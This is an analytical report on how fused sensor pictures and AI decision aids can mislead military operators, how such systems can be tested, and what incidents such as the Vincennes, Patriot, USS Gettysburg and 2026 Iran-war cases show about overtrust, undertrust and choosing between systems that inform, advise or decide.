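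A lost sensor may leave no visible gap. If the less precise of two radars fails, the standard deviation of the position estimate should rise only from 0.89 km to 1 km, which nobody would notice on a screen. But the system loses its only check on the other radar. If the failed sensor was the only one covering an area, that part of the screen goes empty and looks the same as an area with no aircraft.

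The table sets out what an expert would see in each case and which raw information would reveal the problem.

| Failure | What the expert sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects in one track | One symbol, perhaps with odd changes of speed or height | Two separate echoes on a single radar's own display, or a pilot who can see two aircraft |
| One object in two tracks | Two symbols moving in parallel | A constant offset between the radars, or the same transponder code on both tracks |
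| Swapped tracks | Two normal symbols with each other's labels | A transponder code, radio reply or radar signal that no longer fits the label |
| Double counting | One symbol with a high stated confidence | The origin of each report, which leads back to the same measurement |
| Old data shown as current | A symbol that moves smoothly, or a building with an outdated label | The time of the last real measurement, or a recent photograph |
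| Lost sensor | A tidy picture, or an empty area | The status of each sensor, or the absence of traffic that is normally there |

Fusion tends to discard most of the entries in the right-hand column. They belong on the designer's list next to the cues from the interviews, even though few experts would think to ask for them. For example, an officer used to separate displays has never had to wonder whether two reports came from the same radar.

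### When a model labels images or writes the summary

Engineers can measure the standard deviation of a radar's errors on a test range. A learned model that labels images gives a score instead, and a label with a score of 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times out of ten. Somebody has to check how often labels with a given score are right, using images from the place where people will rely on the model.

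Video makes double counting much easier. Suppose a model labels one frame as showing a hostile aircraft, and the label is again four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile. If the system treats five such frames in a row as independent, its estimated probability that the aircraft is hostile rises from 10% to 99% in a fraction of a second. But the frames show the same aircraft from the same angle in the same light, so whatever caused an error in the first frame will probably cause the same error in the other four.

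The stage at which a system combines its sources also affects whether an expert can compare them. Gammelli and colleagues note that modern systems often fuse "features", the intermediate numbers that a model computes from an image or scan, before anything has been labelled. The expert then has no separate camera and radar results to compare, unless the designer also runs each sensor on its own. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) describes a system that merges finished detections instead. An expert can still inspect what each source detected. If a detection arrives late, the filter goes back to a stored earlier state and applies the detection there, up to a maximum delay set by the designers.

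Designers can print the resulting probability beside the symbol, as *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) did in a simulated exercise, but this helps only if the probability is accurate.

A language model that summarises reports may give no number. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst had given a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were already in the air when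 officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

The chatbot inferred an identity, and the report stated it without a probability or any way to trace it to the evidence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was "formatted like any other". Commanders had no sign that this conclusion deserved less confidence than an analyst's. The second use of AI probably made this worse, because a polished report gives readers less reason to ask where its main point came from.

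The evidence for this episode is thinner than the coverage suggests. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also reported it, but all four articles relay one CNN report, which relied on four anonymous sources. A program that counted these articles as four confirmations would make the same mistake as the system that counts a relayed radio warning twice. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

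An enemy can also plant false information in open sources. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that militaries mix their own data with commercial and public information, and that AI makes it easy to produce forged documents and synthetic images. Someone who plants the same forgery in three places makes it look independently confirmed. A summary should therefore link each claim to the passage it came from, give that passage's date and original source, and state which parts of the summary a model wrote.

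### An acceptance test

Tests of fusion systems usually focus on the tracks. Gertz (2002), who assessed trackers for air traffic control at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, measured their accuracy in straight flight, their response to turns, how long they took to start a track and how many false alarms they gave. Gertz also measured how quickly they recovered from wrong associations and how well they coped with biased sensors. A tracker could do well on all of these tests and still display the wrong level of confidence. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular symbol needs that confidence to be right.

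A tester can check it by changing the inputs in ways whose effects are known in advance. The tester first runs a recorded or simulated scenario with known positions and identities and notes what the display shows, then reruns the scenario with one change at a time. The figures below are for the two radars and the ignored radio warning. A tracker with a longer history will give different numbers, which an engineer can calculate by the same rules.

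| Change to the inputs | What the display should show | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the more precise radar | Standard deviation rises from 0.89 km to 2 km | Stated error stays the same |
| Withdraw both radars for a minute | Standard deviation grows to about 3.1 km, and the symbol is marked as old | The symbol glides on unchanged |
| Delay the 104 km reading by ten seconds, keeping its original time | Error is wider until the reading arrives, then the track ends up where it would have been without the delay | The track jumps back towards the aircraft's earlier position |
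| Send the 104 km reading twice | No change | 103.6 km, with a standard deviation of 0.67 km |
| Send the ignored-warning report again through another ship | Probability of hostile stays at 31% | It rises to 64% |
| Add a second, independent sign of hostility | Probability rises to 64% | It stays at 31% |

The last row is there because a system that ignored every second report would pass the two duplication tests. The copies should also arrive by a different route and under a different sender's name, since many systems can filter out identical messages. The tester should try delays just below and just above the maximum the designers allow. The system should drop reports delayed beyond that limit or give them much less weight.

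The same changes can test a language model that writes summaries. The tester can supply one report twice, in different words, and see whether the summary becomes more certain. The tester can also remove the ship's manifest, which should weaken a conclusion about the cargo. If the conclusion stays just as firm, the model was not basing it on the manifest.

Over many runs, the true position should fall within one stated standard deviation about 68% of the time. Of the aircraft that the system rates as about 64% likely to be hostile, roughly two in three should turn out to be hostile. The second check needs simulation, because few crews will ever meet enough hostile aircraft to do it at sea. In live exercises, where nobody knows the true position of every passing airliner, the SIAP System Engineering Task Force suggests comparing the pictures held by different participants. This will reveal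 disagreements but not shared errors, such as when several ships receive the same wrong report.

The tester should read the results from the operator's screen. The task force takes its measurements from the data that a system stores and could display, but an officer cannot use a correct error figure that the display leaves out. An experienced operator who does not know which input has changed should also watch the run and say when the picture becomes less trustworthy.

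A system that fails a withdrawal test may still be usable if operators have a separate panel showing the status of each sensor and the age of each track. Failing a duplication test is more serious because, to correct for it, an operator would have to trace every report back to its origin. The overloaded officers in the naval simulations would not have had time to do this.

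## Incidents in which the picture or its reading was wrong

When a crew fires at the wrong target, observers often blame too much faith in the computer. That is sometimes right, but checking it means answering four questions separately:

1. What did the sensors hold?
2. What did the display show?
3. What did the crew believe?
4. Was the error overtrust, undertrust or neither?

Overtrust is the likely explanation when a crew believed a display that was wrong. A crew that believed something other than what a correct display showed may have distrusted it or never looked at it. The last question is the hardest to answer because it depends on what the crew knew about the system's reliability.

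### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time.

The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that its sensors had given correct data on the airliner. The aircraft was climbing steadily in a civil air corridor and sending a civil transponder code, but an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Other crew members then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at the airfield, because the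 operator had apparently left his equipment set to that range. Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without knowing it.

The display made this easier because the ship's large screens showed where an aircraft was and where it was heading, but its height appeared only as a number on a small screen. A later explanation of the false descent involves track numbers. The airliner's number changed during the encounter, and the old number went to a distant US aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the US aircraft instead of the airliner.

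The crew formed a belief early and fitted later reports to it, much as officers did in the Navy simulations that followed. This seems to be neither overtrust nor undertrust. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) presents the crew as trusting the computer over the evidence, but the recordings don't fit that well, since the computer had the height right and the F-14 identification began with a person. The case for undertrust isn't clear either, because there is little sign that anyone read the correct height and rejected it.

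The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged that the same aircraft was no threat, although his ship was not in a gunfight.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that detects and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can engage them with little human input. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

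Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* reports that the American and British investigations stressed different causes. The US board found that the battery had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. It thought the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. The Royal Air Force's board also criticised the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for opening fire and the battery crew's training. Nobody expected such missiles in that area, and the board thought a deliberate pause could have helped the crew classify the jet correctly. The crew also lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the airspace.

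On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the Patriot's crew thought they were firing at a ballistic missile.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and misclassified only one sortie in 1,000, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so about four alarms in five would have been wrong. The real error rate was probably much lower, but the example shows why a classifier that works well on a test range can mislead people when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

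In the Tornado case, the sensors tracked a descending aircraft that did not identify itself, the display showed it as a missile, and the crew believed the display. This was overtrust, and an error of commission. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on the operators, because they had about a minute to decide, had few other sources to consult, and had learned in training to respond quickly. A Patriot platoon leader whom Shukla quotes said of exercises that "all it trains you to do is just react". The operators could have adjusted how much they relied on the display only if someone had told them how often the classification was wrong.

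### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, it fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025.

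Two systems should have identified the jets as friendly. Identification Friend or Foe, or IFF, sends an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer in code. Link 16 is a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. American Homefront Project (2025) notes that the Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, but IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks. According to Shukla, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 failures a day in the main IFF mode during the week before the shootdown. In the final five hours before it, the crew reset the IFF five times and did not report the resets to the strike group's command.

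TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults described in the investigation. The display sometimes showed old IFF data, showed no replies in that mode, or failed to match replies with the tracks that the ships shared. An operator could therefore see a working screen and still be missing the replies.

The evening went roughly as follows, with times in GMT from Shukla and from the Air Force Times account:

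- **18:15:** The Gettysburg loses Link 16, which does not return until just after 21:00.
- **20:03:** The carrier's jets report that they have released their weapons over Yemen. The Houthis, the armed group they are attacking, respond sooner than the ships expected, and commanders reassign some returning jets to defend the group. The Gettysburg's captain is surprised by this and calls his superiors to say so.
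- **21:51:** The last strike aircraft have landed. Some defensive fighters, a radar plane and jets serving as tankers are still in the air, but observers on the Gettysburg believe that all friendly aircraft are back.
- **23:23:** The ship detects two incoming tracks.
- **23:24 to 23:26:** It fires at the first jet, then at the second 40 seconds to a minute later.

A new watch took over in the combat information centre around the time the jets returned. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

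The sensors still provided useful evidence about the first jet, which was flying at 300 knots and passing through 2,000 feet. It had already checked in with the carrier to land. The display labelled both jets "unknown", and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

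This was an unusual kind of overtrust, because the crew misread a missing signal. Suppose an officer thinks an incoming track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. A missile never answers an IFF challenge. If the IFF system is working and only one friendly jet in 50 fails to answer, silence raises the probability of a missile from 50% to 98%. If the system is down, no jet answers either, so the probability should stay at 50%. The officer therefore needs to know whether the system is working, and the new watch did not know this.

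Overtrust doesn't fully explain the error. The label "unknown" was accurate, because the ship had failed to identify the aircraft. People took the aircraft for a missile, partly because they had been under attack for hours and thought their own jets had landed. Someone who knew tankers were still out might have doubted this, even without an IFF response.

The Navy put a lot of weight on training. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group, its crew gave too little "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake), and cohesion across the group was poor. The summary doesn't mention the identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

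The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a pre-deployment group exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters. The officers who controlled those fighters were on the carrier, while the decision to fire missiles rested with the Gettysburg.

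The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Business Insider reports that the investigators thought fatigue may have played a role. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes them as saying that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's grasp of events. Neither article gives details of how much the crew had slept. It is plausible that tired people failed to question what they saw, but the published findings do not establish this.

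The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which seems to contradict the IFF and radar faults described in the same article. A working IFF would probably have identified the jets. Even without one, a crew that knew the plan or a watch that had heard about the fault might have prevented the shootdown. The faulty equipment left the crew dependent on knowledge they didn't have, which matters more than how these causes are ranked.

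The response after the first missile was also slow. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Under the group's system of "command by negation", a subordinate could act unless a superior objected, so a superior's silence let the firing continue. TWZ also mentions calls to cease fire that the crew ignored or did not hear.

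The delay cannot have caused the first hit, and it may have had little effect on the second shot, which followed within about a minute. Even so, the investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped that shot. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly aircraft, and a prompt order was the surest way to protect it.

They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. Senior officers told TWZ that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

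### The Iran war, 2026

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs to help US commanders choose targets and coordinate operations. Before the war with Iran, it cut the time staff needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

One incident was the destruction of a school in Minab, Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) quotes officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who said that the site entered Maven among other potential targets, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They did not say that Maven's software had nominated it. They put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while some other reports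 put it at more than 170.

Long before the strike, satellite images showed that the school was separate from the base. New walls between them were visible by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports, citing The New York Times, that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school.

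Officials said some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, these staff overtrusted the software, even if it worked as designed, because they relied on a check that nobody had promised them. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some.

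The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by early December. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to wait until after the elections. The explanation of how staff used Maven therefore comes from anonymous officials, most of whom spoke to Bloomberg.

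In the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, which CNN reported on 18 September, the analyst overtrusted the chatbot. The commanders did not know that a chatbot was involved, so their error was to trust the reporting process. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes officials as saying that the government has no single standard for checking information produced by AI. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, but did not say how many.

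A drone strike on a US command post in Kuwait on 1 March involved a different failure. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), soldiers left their bunkers after an "all clear" at about 9:38 am. The drone hit about 20 minutes later and killed six of them. The Army found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected it, so reading the display better would not have helped. The published account does not explain what the "all clear" was based on, so it is unclear whether anyone overtrusted the empty picture.

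### What incident reports cannot show

Because investigators write reports about failures, it is hard to learn from the reports how often reliance goes wrong. Judging from its log, the Gettysburg had nearly 80 IFF failures in the week before the shootdown, and none of them led the crew to fire on a friendly aircraft. Other ships had the same fault. Some of those crews may have noticed it and checked by other means, and others may just have been lucky, but nobody can tell without studying them.

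The same selection distorts the balance between overtrust and undertrust. Undertrust isn't necessarily rare just because none of these incidents is a clear case of it. An officer who distrusts a correct identification and spends ten minutes confirming it by radio usually causes a delay that nobody investigates. Shukla reports that flight operations fell sharply after the Gettysburg shootdown and that missile-defence procedures became more restrictive. Some of that caution was surely justified while the equipment was faulty, but no incident report will show whether it went too far.

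Hindsight also makes the right cue look obvious. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not know. The Navy's investigators found "multiple data points" that marked the Gettysburg's targets as friendly, but they already knew which tracks mattered and what they were. The crew had about two minutes to pick out those points, after an evening of real missile attacks. Holding fire can also be fatal. When the captain of the Vincennes had to decide whether to fire, he knew that in 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired at it, and killed 37 sailors.

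Reports also reflect their purpose. Command investigators have to decide who was at fault, which favours explanations about individuals. The Navy redacted many of the Gettysburg conclusions. In the Minab case, both Palantir and the Pentagon have reasons to place the fault elsewhere.

An organisation can reduce the effect of hindsight by replaying the recorded data to experienced officers who do not know the outcome. They should see everything the crew saw, including the misleading cues, at the original speed. If most of them also fire, replacing the captain will not solve the problem. If most hold their fire, an interviewer can ask which cue stopped them and check whether the crew's display showed it.

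## Choosing whether a system should decide, advise or inform

Even when an organisation knows how accurate a system is, it still has to choose whether the system should inform people by showing them the situation, advise them by recommending an action, or decide and act by itself. The choice depends partly on how good the experts' own judgement is, which psychologists have argued about since the 1950s.

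In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explain why they agreed on most of the points where they had expected to disagree. Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein for his studies of fire commanders whose intuition usually worked.

### Simple formulas against expert judgement

Kahneman's side of the argument goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. Some forecasts were about students' academic success, and others were about whether patients would become violent. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

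Later reviews also found the formulas more accurate, though by a smaller margin. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The formulas were also more accurate than experienced clinicians, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found the formulas somewhat more accurate.

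Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* described the formulas as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinicians. That is accurate, but the two tied in nearly half of the studies. A tie may still be a reason to use the formula, since it is usually cheaper and faster.

Formulas can be more accurate than experts because people are inconsistent, often reaching different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test scores whether 861 patients, whose diagnoses he already had, were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales and built a formula that applied those weights. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than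 the clinician it imitated. The formula added nothing to what the clinician already knew, so its advantage must have come from applying the same weights every time.

### The case for experience

Klein and other "naturalistic" researchers study experts at work and describe many who make good recognition-primed decisions. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Some of the cues they used had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a formula built from adult patients would have misread them.

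A formula also has requirements that many jobs do not meet. Its builders must be confident they have the right variables, and they need a reliable measure of the outcome and many similar cases. The benefit must justify the cost, and conditions must be stable enough that the formula will not soon be out of date. Bank loans meet these requirements, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers. House fires mostly do not, because nobody has recorded the heat, the noise and the effect of water in thousands of burning houses, along with whether the floor collapsed.

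The two camps also held experts to different standards. Meehl compared them with a formula, while naturalistic researchers usually compare them with their colleagues. A clinician can be better than all her colleagues and still be less accurate than a formula, so a good reputation doesn't settle whether she should make the final decision.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. First, the environment must contain cues that have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

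A neonatal nurse meets both conditions, because infection produces early signs and she soon finds out which babies were ill. A stock trader does not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters don't meet it either. In a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock, experts predicted no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

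Feedback can also be misleading. One early 20th-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he was often right. But he tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was probably infecting them himself.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a system should decide, advise or inform, because a skilled intuition and a lucky guess can feel the same. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he came to know each one. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

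Expertise can also vary between tasks within one job. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. An organisation therefore has to check the two conditions for each task, not just ask whether its people are experts.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as environments that have valid cues but a lot of uncertainty. In air defence, good feedback is harder to get than valid cues. An officer who leaves an ambiguous aircraft alone sees that it did not attack, but may never learn why it ignored radio calls. Few officers experience a real attack. Simulators give quick feedback, but officers who train on them learn the habits of an invented enemy.

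According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas clearly outperform people in two kinds of environment. In one, the cues are so weak that people miss them or weigh them inconsistently. In the other, the cues are so regular that people fail only through lapses of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports. Experts are therefore strongest where cues are good but varied. This comparison was with formulas available in 2009, and newer models can learn cues from images and free text, so some tasks that suited experts then may suit a system now.

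### Four stages that a system can take over

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that a system can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor that flags an abnormal reading helps gather information, and a program that turns symptoms into a diagnosis interprets it. A program that recommends a treatment does part of the choosing, and an automatic drug pump carries out the action.

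Each stage can be more or less automatic. At the choosing stage, a system might list several options, recommend one, or carry one out unless someone vetoes it. A system that only informs people stops after interpreting the information. A system that advises also proposes an action, and a system that decides chooses the action while people supervise.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared more and less automated versions of a task. They ranked the versions by how automated they were and calculated how closely the ranks matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. While the system worked, people tended to perform better with more automation (+0.51). In nine of the experiments the system also broke down, and people had to do the task by hand. People who had used more automation then tended to perform worse (−0.34), which researchers call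 the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

The damage was greatest when automation went beyond interpreting information to choosing actions. One explanation is that people who choose their own actions have to keep track of the situation, and so are better prepared to take over. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The evidence behind that figure is limited, because only two of the six measured a manual takeover, and both came from a team that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. Breakdowns are also easy to notice, so the finding may not apply to a system that keeps running but gives wrong advice.

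The larger dispute is whether the effect applies to experts at all. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured a takeover, and the amount of automation made no difference. They also report that automating more of licensed nuclear plant operators' procedures in a full-scale simulator did not change their routine performance or workload. More automation was associated with a better understanding of the situation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

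Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) set out the full case against the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study had not properly tested it. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

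Neither side has enough data on experts who have to take over from a failed system. Keeping people involved in choosing still seems a sensible default where they may have to take over. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) also gives this some support. In its experiment, people responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found and identified targets but they kept control of weapon release than they did under full automation.

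### The Navy's prototype display

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy paid for research that led to a display for the two main decision-makers in a ship's combat information centre. The designers deliberately left the decisions to these officers. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison contrast a "command" display, which only tells people what to do, with a "status" display, which shows them what is happening and why it matters. An officer who gets only a command has to infer the situation from it before judging whether it makes sense. Officers who tried early versions also wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire.

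The prototype had six parts:

| Part | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | Height, speed, course and so on, with a label of "threat" or "non-threat" |
| Track history | A plot of where the aircraft had been, with its likely weapon range and the ship's own |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest moment for each planned action, and which ones the crew had taken |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the label, and the assumptions needed to accept it |
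| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares for how well the track fitted templates of known threats |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks, with the latest warning about each |

The prototype interpreted each track by labelling and ranking it, and its response manager prompted officers to take actions already laid down in their orders. The prototype was therefore not neutral, although it did not choose whether to fire.

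Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight experienced teams in a simulator. After training and two practice scenarios, each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The order varied between teams. The scenarios packed many tracks into a short time, and a significant number of these tracks were highly ambiguous.

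The researchers asked each team at set times which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios. There was no clear difference late in the scenarios, perhaps because the critical tracks were obvious by then. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

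The prototype display made no difference to how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated with radar. Several experts argued that these actions are provocative, and that a commander who understands the situation well may be right to hold back. That is plausible, but it also means that this result is not evidence that the display helped.

The paper's abstract goes further than its detailed results when it reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. Officers exchanged less sensor data by voice and seemed to ask fewer questions about speed, height and identity. But there was no difference in clarifying messages as a whole, which made up about a fifth of the total.

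Officers looked at the prototype in about two-thirds of the observers' checks and rated its usefulness at 6 out of 7. The exception was the comparison with threat templates, which the designers had expected to suit the officers' habit of matching features. The officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the next version. They may have disliked it because it did the matching for them, whereas the track history helped them do it themselves. The researchers could not confirm this because they lacked the resources to test each part separately. Officers also asked to be able to override the display's priorities and threat labels.

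The result is encouraging, since the teams were experienced and had used the display only briefly. But the display's designers ran the test themselves, with only eight teams. The paper describes no run in which the display gave a wrong label and doesn't count attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. The officers believed the display would help prevent such attacks, but the experiment did not show this. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, acknowledge that much remained to be learned about designing such systems and training people to use them.

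### A risk score for premature babies

In a much larger trial that measured deaths as an outcome, hospitals tested a system that informs people. Before a premature baby with an infection looks ill, its heart rate often varies less than usual and sometimes slows briefly. These changes are hard to see on an ordinary monitor. Software called HeRO turns them into one number, which estimates how many times more likely than average the baby is to become seriously ill with an infection in the next 24 hours.

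*Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates* (Moorman et al., 2011) reports a randomised trial with 3,003 babies in nine US intensive care units. The software calculated a heart rate score for every baby, but staff could see it for half of them. The trial did not require staff to do anything about a high score. Of the babies whose scores were visible, 8.1% died, compared with 10.2% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 48 babies.

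This is some of the best evidence that a computed score can help experts, but it is not conclusive. The main outcome the researchers chose in advance, the number of days a baby was alive and off a ventilator, improved from 93.6 to 95.9 out of 120, which could easily be chance. The difference in deaths was only just statistically significant. Staff knew which babies had a visible score, and some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that made the monitor.

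If the effect is real, it probably comes from combining different evidence. The software detects weak patterns over hours of heartbeats, a kind of task people do badly. The nurse sees the baby's colour and behaviour, which the software does not monitor. Staff cannot tell from a high score what is wrong, so someone still has to examine the baby and order tests.

### When an expert plus a system beats the better of the two

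An expert working with a good system often does no better than the better of the two alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on this in 2024. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People with a system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better.

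When the people were better than the system, combining the two outperformed the people alone by an average of 0.46, but when the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone by an average of 0.54. Results varied hugely between experiments, and most of the systems were simple classifiers that are now out of date.

A made-up example shows how a good doctor can worsen the results of a more accurate system. Suppose that each of 100 X-rays either shows a fracture or does not. The system reads 90 of them correctly and the doctor reads 80 correctly. Both are right on 74, only the system is right on 16, only the doctor is right on 6, and neither is right on 4. They therefore disagree on the 22 X-rays that only one of them reads correctly.

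If the doctor always defers to the system, the pair gets 90 right. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, the pair gets about 85. If she could overrule it only in the six cases where she alone is right, the pair would get 96. To improve on the system, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. A stronger expert is probably better at judging when to overrule the system, which would explain Vaccaro's result.

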